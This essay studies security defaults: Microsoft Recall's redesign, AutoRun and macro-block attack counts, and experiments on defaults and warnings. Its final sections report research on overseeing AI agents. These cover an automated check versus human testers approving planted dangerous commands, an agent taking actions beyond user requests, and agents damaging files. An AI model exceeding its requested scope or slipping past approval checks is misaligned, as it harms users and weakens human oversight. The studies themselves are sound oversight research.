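On 7 June, Microsoft announced three changes in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would be off unless the user chose it during setup. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which checks a person's face, fingerprint or PIN, and pass that check again to see or search their snapshots. Windows would decrypt the snapshots only after the check. Microsoft also said it had encrypted the search index, which suggests Beaumont was right about the original version.

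The company linked these changes to its Secure Future Initiative, a security programme it had started in November 2023 after Chinese hackers read American officials' email through its cloud service. On 3 May 2024 Microsoft expanded the programme, whose principles include "secure by default", and declared security its top priority. The initiative did not stop Microsoft from announcing Recall with its original design seventeen days later, at its largest event for the new PCs. Microsoft cited the principle after critics had shown what was wrong with that design. The principle may still have helped employees who wanted the change, but the public statements are not enough to establish this.

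One critic in Tsai's collection of reactions pointed out that the new setup screen put "Yes, save" where people expect a "Next" button, so users who clicked through without reading would turn Recall on. The critic would have preferred a separate choice between on and off, with "Next" as its own button. Recall was off by default in the sense that nothing happened until the user agreed, but everyone setting up one of these computers would be asked once, as Europeans were with Windows telemetry. How many people ended up with Recall on therefore depended heavily on the design of that screen, which was made by Microsoft, a company that wanted people to use the feature.

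A commenter on Tsai's post had a more basic objection, that once Microsoft secured the database, people would stop asking whether the feature should exist. Some critics of Go's telemetry had similarly cared less about its design than about whether it should exist.

### Withdrawal, redesign and release

On 13 June, five days before the computers went on sale, Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch. Recall would go first to members of the Windows Insider Program, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. The default did not change again, but far fewer people could turn Recall on.

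Microsoft said it wanted more feedback and a feature that met its standards for quality and security, but it named no specific flaw. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* attributes the delay to Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher in Zürich who had released a program that extracted and displayed everything Recall had saved. Bowden argued that testing with Insiders from the start would have exposed the problems, and that Microsoft skipped this testing to keep Recall secret until the May event and exclusive to the new computers.

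Recall's return took longer than the "coming weeks" that Microsoft first promised. In August Microsoft set a date of October, but Insiders did not get the redesigned version until November, according to Voss. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), published on 27 September, had described the new design. Recall now processes snapshots inside an enclave, a part of memory that even an administrator's programs cannot read. The decryption keys depend on a security chip and on the user's Windows Hello identity. Access expires after a while, and the user then has to pass the Windows Hello check again. Microsoft's security team and an outside company also tried to break in.

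Microsoft released Recall as an opt-in feature in April 2025, about ten months later than first planned. The release initially left out Europe, according to a headline in WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026). That month, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office strongly urged administrators there to disable Recall, which it said still posed "substantial and unacceptable" security, legal and privacy problems.

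### Effects of the default and of the protections

Microsoft changed the default and strengthened the security together, but the two measures help different people:

| Change | Whom it protects | From what |
|---|---|---|
| Off until the user agrees | People who never choose Recall | Having a record of their screen at all |
| Windows Hello check | People who use Recall | Somebody else at the keyboard, and programs trying to change Recall's settings |
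| Encryption and the enclave | People who use Recall | Malware that reads the files on the disk, and other users of the computer |
| Filter for passwords and card numbers, on by default | People who use Recall | Losing the most sensitive details if a thief gets the rest |
| Option to remove Recall from Windows | People who don't want it | Somebody turning it on later |

Keeping Recall off by default mainly protects people who ignore the feature, because there are no snapshots for a thief to steal. It does nothing for people who turn Recall on, and they depend entirely on the other protections. The option to remove Recall matters less in practice than the table may suggest, because users have to find it in Windows' settings, and Spool's survey of Word users suggests that few people go looking.

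Having Recall off by default does not protect users if an attacker can turn it on, so the default relies partly on the sign-in check. In June 2024 a tester reported turning Recall on remotely, on a computer without the special chip, and finding a way to hide the icon that tells users when it is saving snapshots. In the redesign, anyone changing Recall's security settings must first pass the Windows Hello check.

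Nobody can measure how much the new default and the new encryption each contributed, because no customer ever used a version with only one of them. Malware had not harmed any customers through Recall before the reversal, so the case against the first version rests on demonstrations. Beaumont and Hagenah both built working tools, which were strong evidence of what an attacker could do but could not show how often attackers would try.

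Microsoft changed Recall's default before release, so the change broke nobody's work. When Microsoft blocked internet macros, by contrast, companies lost the use of spreadsheets. This difference is one reason Microsoft could act much faster on Recall. Recall is good evidence that criticism can reverse a default while a feature is still new, but weak evidence about features that people already rely on.

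A default set on one computer also gives no choice to the people its user talks with. Someone who sends a message that deletes itself after a day cannot know whether the recipient has Recall on, and Recall may keep a picture of the message. The messaging app Signal responded by blocking Recall (Schneier 2025, *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*). Recall doesn't save copy-protected video, so Signal's Windows 11 app began marking its own window as protected in the same way by default. Other software makers, including the browser company Brave, later blocked Recall too.

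### The dispute of 2026

In April 2026 Hagenah published a second tool, which worked against the redesigned Recall. He found the enclave itself "rock solid", but the data was vulnerable after leaving it. Once the user passed the Windows Hello check, malware already running on the computer could collect the snapshots Recall decrypted for the user, without administrator rights. Windows Central reported that the tool could also obtain a limited amount of data without the check.

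Hagenah had reported his findings to Microsoft on 6 March, and on 3 April the company classified the report as "not a vulnerability". David Weston, a Microsoft vice president for security, said that the tool did not get past a security boundary and that the time limit on access reduced the damage malicious queries could do, according to a statement reproduced in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*.

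Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sided with the company, arguing that Recall protects the data as Microsoft had said it would, and that a program that runs after the user signs in to Windows can reach what the user can reach. Bowden had made much the same point in 2024. However, Microsoft had said in its September 2024 post that the time limit restricted malware trying to "ride along" with the user's sign-in, which is what Hagenah's tool did. The post claimed only that the limit "restricts" such malware, so it was not strictly false, but many readers would have expected more protection.

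Microsoft had made a similar distinction with AutoRun. The classification affects whether the company issues a fix. GeekWire reported in April that criminals had already written code to take Recall's snapshots, but gave no number of victims.

For people who use Recall, the new design is still much better than the one Beaumont examined, because an infostealer can no longer copy a readable file. To get most of the data, it has to be on the computer when the user opens Recall. Hagenah's finding did not affect people who never turned Recall on, because they have no snapshots to steal.

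### Recall and Context Vault in late 2026

By April 2026, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall, according to GeekWire. When the site asked about wider availability, Microsoft pointed to two old blog posts. In January Bowden had reported that the company was rethinking Recall and its other AI features in Windows. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, recalls that the sources for such reports thought Recall had failed to deliver what Microsoft intended, and that the company was looking at ways to develop the idea, perhaps under another name.

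Microsoft has also moved away from the Copilot+ brand, which Recall helped to launch. In September, Giret (2026) reported in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* that the company had not used the name to market its latest Surface computers. Recall may have contributed to that, but Microsoft may have had other reasons.

In October 2026 journalists reported on an app codenamed Project Pantheon and now called Context Vault, which had appeared as an unlisted entry in Microsoft's online store that summer. Users add web pages, files, pieces of text or recordings themselves, then search them by asking questions in a chat window. The app takes no automatic screenshots. It isn't part of Windows, so users also have to install it, which means that in effect they opt in first to the app and then to each item.

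That removes most of the objections to Recall, along with its main attraction. Users must save something to Context Vault before they can find it again, whereas Recall was meant for things they hadn't thought to save. The app also brings new risks. It can use cloud AI models, so it works without the special chip but may send saved material off the computer. Other companies' AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also connect to it. WinFuture notes that it is unclear how the cloud models would handle personal data. Microsoft has reportedly considered encryption, a Windows Hello check and separate permissions for each app, but has confirmed none of them. The first reactions were mostly negative, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*.

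Microsoft has not announced a release date for Context Vault, and Huculak found no evidence that it will replace Recall. A brief German report from November, *Windows 11* (2026), suggests that Microsoft may instead offer Recall more widely after further changes. In August OpenAI gave Mac users Computer History, which lets ChatGPT remember what they do on their computers. Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* compared it to Recall.

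## Measured harm before and after a default changed

Of the five features, only AutoRun and Office macros have published attack counts from both before and after the default changed. Microsoft counted infections on Windows computers, and the email security company Proofpoint counted criminal campaigns that used macros. Both counts fell by more than half. It is harder to show that the new defaults caused the falls, or that attackers did not do the same damage by another route (substitution).

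### AutoRun infections in 2011

Microsoft's figures come mainly from its Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that finds and deletes common malware. Windows Update delivers a new version every month. The tool ran on more than 600 million computers a month (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011, *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*). Its counts are a closer measure of harm than antivirus reports because it finds malware already on a computer, whereas antivirus programs also report the attacks they stop.

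In February 2011 Microsoft began sending the safer AutoRun default to XP and Vista through Windows Update, and more than 500 million computers installed it within months. By May, Microsoft's malware removal tool was finding 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on XP, and 74% fewer on Vista, than in 2010. The Register reported 1.3 million fewer infections across the two systems in the three months after the change than in the three months before.

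The worms might have been declining anyway, so the table includes two groups of computers whose default did not change that February. XP with Service Pack 2 kept the old default because Microsoft no longer supported it and did not send it the update. Windows 7 already had the safer default. The figures for these two groups come from Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade*. The other percentages come from Computerworld, and the figures for Rimecud, one of the worms that relied most on AutoRun, come from Faulhaber and colleagues.

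| Windows version | AutoRun default | AutoRun-related infections, January to May 2011 | Rimecud infections per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 2 | Old default, no update | Little change | No figure |
| XP Service Pack 3 | Changed in February 2011 | Down 62% | Down 2.7 |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | Changed in February 2011 | Down 68% | Down 1.3 |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | Changed in February 2011 | Down 82% | Down 2.2 |
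| Windows 7 | Safer since 2009 | Little change | Down 0.1 |

Infections fell where the default changed and hardly moved elsewhere, as one would expect if the update was the cause. Windows 7 is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because it had few of these infections to begin with. In 2010 about 13% of XP users with Microsoft's free antivirus program reported one of the AutoRun worms in a given month, compared with 9% of Windows 7 users. Yet XP users were nearly ten times as likely to end up infected, according to *Breaking up the Romance between Malware and Autorun* (Stewart, 2011). Stewart, who worked on Microsoft's malware team, thought the AutoRun default was quite possibly part of the reason, but XP and Windows 7 differed in many other ways.

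XP Service Pack 2 is the better comparison because it treated USB drives the same way as Service Pack 3. But the only evidence on Service Pack 2 is one sentence in Threatpost that gives no number, and the same article reports the 62% fall for XP Service Pack 1. Computerworld and *Windowsの自動実行機能 (Autorun) の無効化の効果について考える* (2011), a post by Microsoft's Japanese security team, report it for Service Pack 3. People who stayed on an unsupported version may also have used their computers differently.

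### The peak of June 2010

Monthly infections peaked at about 1.8 million in June 2010, eight months before Microsoft pushed out the update, and fell to just over 400,000 by May 2011. Softpedia (2011) quotes Stewart as saying that infections "started their decline when the update was released", which does not fit a peak the previous summer. Software makers also tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and a count that starts from a high point often falls without any intervention.

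This probably explains only a little of the drop on XP. The infection rate in May 2011 was 59% below the 2010 rate and 62% below the January 2011 rate, so the January rate must have been about 8% above the 2010 rate (0.41 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 1.08). The 8% is rough because the first percentage may cover XP versions that the second leaves out, but it makes a steep decline before the update unlikely.

The removal tool looks only for malware families on Microsoft's list, and according to Microsoft, it was still extending its detection of three worm families in June 2011. The tool also reaches computers mostly through Windows Update, which delivered the AutoRun change too. The figures therefore include few of the computers that nobody updates, which are probably among the most infected.

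Microsoft also could not tell how a given computer had caught its worm, so Shostack avoided writing "infected because of AutoRun". Faulhaber and colleagues divided each malware family's infections equally among the routes it was known to use. Conficker had four routes (a Windows flaw, guessed passwords, AutoRun on USB drives and AutoRun on network drives), so 100 Conficker infections counted as 25 for each. By this method AutoRun accounted for 43% of the infections they analysed in the first half of 2011, but a different way of dividing them would change the figure. The percentages in the table avoid this problem because they count every infection by a worm that could use AutoRun, whichever route it took.

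Antivirus reports are more mixed. Stewart described a "secondhand smoke" effect, in which attempts to infect computers that were already protected also fell. Jerry Bryant of Microsoft told Computerworld that this was because fewer infected computers were trying to spread the worms. Detections by the company's antivirus product for businesses dropped by about 80% between February and May. But Faulhaber and colleagues report that detections of generic AutoRun worms across Microsoft's antivirus products fell only about 1%, from 3.72 million in the first quarter to 3.68 million in the second.

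The quarterly figures blur a change made in the middle of the first quarter, but a 1% fall is still hard to reconcile with an 80% fall. One possible explanation is that infected USB sticks stayed in circulation. Antivirus programs report a worm's file on a stick even when Windows no longer offers to run it. The update would then have stopped many infections without removing the worms. In December 2012, *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* (Poremba, 2012) reported that AutoRun malware was back.

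### Substitution by worms

Some worm authors switched to infecting computers from USB drives through the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet had made famous. Faulhaber and colleagues found that attacks on this flaw rose sharply in the second quarter of 2011, just after the AutoRun update, and that many came from older malware families that had relied on AutoRun or on malicious shortcuts.

The rise looks larger than it was because each affected computer reported the attack eight times on average. Microsoft had also fixed the flaw in August 2010, so the attack worked only on computers without the fix. Some other worms and viruses spread more widely in the same months, on XP and Vista as well as Windows 7. But the overall infection rate, which covers every malware family the removal tool looks for, fell on XP and Vista. Up to the middle of 2011, substitution therefore offset at most part of the gain.

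### Macro campaigns in 2021 and 2022

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) counts campaigns, meaning sets of malicious emails that its researchers examined by hand and judged to belong together. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the number of campaigns using macros fell by about 66%, while the number using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%.

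Container files, such as ZIP archives, RAR archives and ISO files (copies of a whole disc), hold other files. They helped attackers get around the macro block, which depends on the Mark of the Web. Windows put the mark on the downloaded container but often not on the document inside, so Office treated the document as a local file and offered the "Enable Content" button. Attackers could also leave out macros and include a shortcut that started their program when the victim clicked it.

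Between October 2021 and June 2022, the number of shortcut campaigns Proofpoint saw each month rose by 1,675%, but only from fewer than ten to just over 70, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022). Campaigns using VBA macros fell from just under 70 to about 21, while those using containers rose from about 70 to nearly 200. Proofpoint was therefore seeing more campaigns of these kinds by the end of the period, although some may be counted as both macro and container campaigns, since a container can hold a document with macros. A campaign may consist of a few emails or a great many, and the figures don't include how many people opened the files.

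A single gang could also change the count. Use of Excel 4.0 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was sending more email, and dropped in April when that group slowed down and tried other file types.

### The effect of an announcement

The block cannot have directly caused most of the fall in macro campaigns. Microsoft announced it in February 2022 but scheduled its release to the main channel for June, the last month of Proofpoint's count, so few Office users had it for more than a few weeks of that period. When Microsoft withdrew the block in July, attackers did not return to macros in large numbers. Sherrod DeGrippo of Proofpoint told Computer Weekly that attackers had started working on ways around the block as soon as Microsoft announced it.

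Criminals who send malware by email choose an attachment for every campaign, but they need time to build and test a new kind, so the announcement gave them a deadline. They also copy each other. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes one group adopting a technique and several others using it within weeks or months, so a few large groups could shift the whole count. People on old versions of Office, which never got the block, probably received fewer malicious macros as well. The announcement may also have prompted some administrators to turn on the 2016 policy early, but there is no count of how many did.

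Announcing a change of default does not always have this effect. Microsoft said in April 2009 that it would change the AutoRun default on XP and Vista, but by Stewart's figures, detections of generic AutoRun worms rose from about 1.3 million in the first quarter of 2010 to 3.3 million in the last. A worm that has been released keeps copying itself without further action by its writer, and worm writers had little reason to switch methods while most XP computers still had the old default.

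Measuring the macro block from the day it reached users would have shown almost no effect, because attackers had already moved away from macros. For AutoRun, the right starting point is the date of the automatic update.

### How malware arrives now

Attackers' use of macros did not recover. A Proofpoint follow-up, which CyberScoop reported in May 2023, covered the period up to that March and again found a fall of nearly 66% in macro campaigns. IBM counted emails instead, and saw 93% fewer with VBA macros in 2023 than a year earlier and almost none after late March. Proofpoint found that attackers had not settled on one replacement. They were trying old file types and unusual combinations, and no technique worked reliably for everyone.

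Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that malware made up only 4–6% of harmful email attachments and links in the second quarter of 2026. The rest aimed to steal passwords, usually through a fake sign-in page. Web pages were the most common type of attachment at 38%, followed by PDFs at 27%. Word documents made up 9%, and many now carry a QR code that leads to a fake page. ISO files and shortcuts, which were common in 2022, no longer have their own category.

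Attackers also use routes other than email, so a small share of malware in email does not mean that little malware gets through. In a ClickFix attack, a web page shows a fake error message or a fake human-verification test and tells the visitor to copy and run a command. The user does by hand what a macro used to do, so blocking macros does not prevent the attack. By 2025, ClickFix had become the most common way for attackers to get in, according to SC Media's account of Microsoft's annual report. Microsoft also found that year that 28% of the breaches its response team investigated began with phishing or another deception. Microsoft (2026) still lists ClickFix among the techniques that work.

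Attackers clearly switched methods, but it is unclear how much of the block's benefit this undid. Measuring that would require a count of successful infections by every route over several years, which neither Proofpoint nor IBM has published. Indirect evidence suggests that the block did some good. Criminals could have used shortcuts and ISO files long before 2022 but mostly chose macros, presumably because macros worked better, so switching should have made their attacks less effective. That advantage may not have lasted, because the block also pushed attackers to experiment, and ClickFix may work as well as macros did. The block probably reduced harm, but by much less than 66%.

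After one route for attacks is closed, attackers may take a while to replace it. In March 2026 Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out tools for stealing passwords. By June, phishing linked to it had fallen by 92%, and no other service had replaced it at that scale. But attempts to deceive people through calls on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. The next edition of Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reported a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of September, which a count ending in June would have missed.

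### Uncounted costs and missing figures

Microsoft and Proofpoint counted attacks, but there is no matching count of the legitimate work that the new defaults interrupted. The only evidence of that disruption is complaints, such as those about USB modems and spreadsheets. A fall in infections can therefore show that a default made people safer, but not that the benefit outweighed the disruption. Both companies also had an interest in the results, since Microsoft was judging its own decision and Proofpoint sells protection against malicious email.

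There are no comparable figures for JavaScript because browser makers never turned it off for ordinary users. Faulhaber and colleagues counted attacks that used web pages and scripts, and most of these attacks loaded a malicious page inside an innocent one, but there is no later period with scripts off for comparison. Comparing people who disable JavaScript with everyone else would not isolate its effect, since those people tend to be more careful in other ways.

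Telemetry leaves nothing behind that a removal tool could count, so regulators measured the data Windows sent. This shows users' exposure but not whether they were harmed.

Recall has no "before" period to compare, because Microsoft changed the default before any customer had the feature. An experiment could have turned Recall on by default for some testers and off for others, but it would have shown how many kept each setting, not how many thieves tried to steal the snapshots.

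## Experiments on defaults and permission prompts

Counts of attacks before and after a default was reversed don't show how much of the difference the default caused, but experiments come closer to showing it. Economists and psychologists have run dozens of experiments on defaults, mostly in health, shopping and environmental choices. Security researchers have studied whether people heed warnings, and in 2026 Anthropic and several independent researchers published studies of how people check the actions of AI agents.

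### How strongly defaults hold

In April 1998 a large American health care and insurance company began enrolling new employees in its pension savings plan automatically unless they declined. Until then, employees had to sign up. By default, the company put 3% of their salary into a low-risk fund, but they could change the rate and the fund at any time. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year after the change with people hired in the year before it, when both groups had been in the job for 3 to 15 months. With automatic enrolment, 86% were in the plan, compared with 37% without it.

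The default also determined how much most of them saved. Among the automatically enrolled savers, 76% contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only 11% of the earlier savers had chosen. Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of the new employees would have joined on their own at a different rate, in most cases probably a higher one. The default raised saving among people who would not otherwise have joined but lowered it among some who would have. A permissive software default can likewise leave some careful users with a looser setting than they would have picked if the program had asked.

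The study was not a randomised experiment, because the two groups joined the company in different years. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period when it introduced automatic enrolment, but that made little difference. Employees who gained earlier access without automatic enrolment had a participation rate of 49%, the same as those who had waited a year. Nobody in the automatic group had worked there for more than 15 months, so the figures do not show whether people move away from a default over several years.

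*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, covering 73,675 people, more than half of them in a single trial with German energy customers. Where people had a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. The default had the expected effect in 46 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and made people less likely to choose it in two. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies did.

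A shift of 27 points is much smaller than Spool's survey of Word users might suggest, in which more than 95% had kept every setting. But Spool measured something different, the share of people who had changed nothing, and some of them may have been happy with the settings they had. Most experiments also put the choice in front of people, whereas many software users never open the settings menu.

Some experiments include a third group that has to choose, with nothing preselected. In an organ donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults*, 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default. Most people were willing to donate, but the opt-in default hid this. The result may not carry over to software. Microsoft would have to ask everyone a neutral question about sending full telemetry to find out, and the share who agreed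 might be much closer to the opt-in figure.

### Why people keep a default

Researchers have three main explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as advice from whoever set it, as Madrian and Shea think many employees did with the 3% rate. And people tend to treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

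Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how far each explanation applied to each study. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like advice or the status quo, but effort made no measurable difference. The researchers urge caution about this because the raters worked from descriptions of the studies, and few of the studies had varied how hard it was to opt out.

Effort probably matters more in software than it did in those experiments. Opting out often means finding a setting, and the software's maker decides how hard that setting is to find, as Mozilla did with JavaScript in Firefox and Microsoft did with Basic telemetry in Windows 10.

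A default can also act as implied advice, because someone who finds a feature switched on may reasonably assume that its maker thinks it safe for most people. This depends on trust, and one study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite found that defaults have less influence on people who distrust whoever chose them.

Loss aversion should matter mainly for features that people already use, which fits the contrast between Recall and macros. But a company whose spreadsheets stop working has lost something real, so its complaints don't need a psychological explanation.

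Defaults probably have less influence on people with strong preferences. Jachimowicz and colleagues could not test this, but it would explain why some people take the trouble to block scripts with NoScript or switch off an agent's prompts.

### Whether people heed warnings

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, invited 60 people to a laboratory for what they described as a study of online shopping. The participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase the researchers sent them a fake email from the shop, with a link to a copy of its login page. Most participants followed the link, and what happened next depended on their browser:

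- Ten people saw no warning, and nine of them typed in their login details.
- Ten saw a small box from Internet Explorer that they could only dismiss. Again nine gave their details.
- Twenty used a version of Internet Explorer that replaced the page with a full-screen warning, and nine gave their details.
- Twenty saw Firefox's warning, which dimmed the page and offered a choice between leaving and continuing. All of them left.

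The small box could take five seconds to appear and vanished if the user was typing, so six of the ten people missed it at least once. The full-screen warning looked like the message that Internet Explorer showed for faulty security certificates, which people often saw on sites they trusted. Half of the people shown the full-screen warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. One participant believed the warning but went ahead "since it gave me the option of still proceeding", taking the one-click override as a sign that the danger was small.

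The groups were small. People also kept the browser they already used, so Firefox users may have been more careful to begin with. The fake emails arrived just when participants expected a message from the shop, which made the trick more convincing than most.

Permission lists on phones did worse than Firefox's warning. In 2011 Android listed the permissions an app wanted before installing it, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In both studies about 17% looked at the permissions. Ten of the 25 did not know the list existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

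The wording was partly to blame. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls. Repetition probably contributed too. About 90% of apps asked for some permission, and three participants said they used to read the list but had stopped. The list still helped a minority, since a fifth of the people in the laboratory study could describe an app they had refused because of its permissions.

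*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the largest study, used Firefox and Chrome telemetry to track 25.4 million warnings shown during real browsing between April and July 2013. Users could override all of these warnings, and the table gives the share they overrode. Certificate warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
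| Site that spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Fake site that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six kinds of warning, people heeded the warning more often than not. Earlier laboratory studies of a similar Firefox certificate warning had found override rates of 55% to 80%. In one of them, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory studies can therefore make people look more careless than they are at home.

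The telemetry came only from people who had agreed to share data, about 1% of users in Firefox's case, and they may have been more willing than others to click through a dialog box. The researchers also could not tell which certificate warnings were false alarms.

### Why some warnings work

False alarms explain much of the gap between the kinds of warning. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on a Google list of dangerous sites that was almost always right. Certificate warnings often came from a harmless mistake by the site's owner, and an earlier study found such mistakes on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. Someone who has clicked through many of these warnings without harm has some reason to click through the next one.

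How often a browser repeats a warning also affects its override rate. Firefox normally remembered a user's decision to trust a site with a faulty certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt point out that if a person leaves one such site and visits a second one nine times, Firefox would record one override out of two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome nine out of ten, or 90%. Part of Chrome's 70.2% override rate may therefore come from counting repeat visits, and part from users who had seen so many warnings that they stopped reading them. Chrome users also overrode the most common kind of certificate error more often than the rarer kinds, and did so faster.

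*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a security warning weakened by the second time they saw it and kept weakening with each repetition. People can carry this habit over to similar-looking warnings elsewhere, as seems to have happened with Internet Explorer. However, a 2019 study by Busse and colleagues repeated an earlier habituation experiment with an added money incentive and apparently could not reproduce its data, according to *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026).

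Requiring extra clicks did little to stop people from overriding browser warnings. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to override, but 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users overrode theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click whatever they need to, but that a harder obstacle might still deter them. Microsoft's macro block, which has no override button, may be such an obstacle.

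A good warning also protects people who misunderstand it. Two participants in Egelman's study closed the full-screen warning without reading it, then went back to the email and tried the link again four or five times. They thought the site was broken, so they never gave it their passwords. Egelman and colleagues call this failing safely.

Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, noted that better designs had since led more people to heed browser warnings, although many still did not understand them.

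An AI agent's permission prompts lack most of what made Firefox's warnings effective. They appear dozens of times in a session, look much alike, and nearly always concern something harmless. A user who leaves a suspicious website usually loses little, but refusing an agent's request delays work the user asked for.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, which could mean that they click without reading or that nearly all the requests are safe. To find out which, Anthropic studied what people do when a request is dangerous. It published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that new sessions on most of its paid plans would start in auto mode.

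Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it called a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then ran auto mode's automated check on the same commands.

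The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check had let through. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
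| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As a rough estimate from the table, the check and the testers together would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, little more than half a point above the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check stopped, but only 5% of the ones it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the missed commands instead of 6. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to spot too, though 6 is a small number to base this on.

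Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Habituation could explain the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Either way, habituation cannot be the main reason testers approved most of the dangerous commands, because about five in six approved the command even early on.

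A likelier reason is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Many people in the certificate study clicked through the warnings because they felt safe in a laboratory, and paid testers in an artificial environment could easily have felt the same. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made the testers more careful, but evidently not by much.

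Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer auto mode, which lets Claude Code work longer without stopping. The experiment also measured only whether the check stopped dangerous commands, so a check that refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands its check would have stopped in the same sessions. Clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest kind for an automated check to recognise.

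The comparison is with typical reviewers, which suits a decision about a default because defaults mostly affect typical users. It does not show that the check is better than a developer who reads every command carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when the stakes are high, such as when it changes systems that customers are using.

### Independent studies of agent approvals

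In a smaller experiment without Anthropic's involvement, people did much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people with no background in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed each action. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

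The standing rules worked worst, stopping 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than approving each action did and 14.5 points fewer than the model did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the time saved was too small to be sure of once Yan included the time spent setting them up.

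Yan's figures also allow an estimate of how many excessive actions each group stopped. At four rules per person, the 140 rules imply a group of 35 people, who together faced 245 such actions and stopped 97, or about 40%. It follows that the people who approved each action stopped about 60%, and the model about 54%. The difference between 60% and 54% is well within the study's margin of error, so it does not show that people are better than a model. But 60% is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

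Several differences could account for this. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so they had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of good ones. Yan's prompts also described everyday actions, such as a purchase or a deletion, whereas a coding agent asks the user to approve a line of code.

Developers often cannot tell from a permission prompt what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves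 whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they cannot show how often prompts prevent it.

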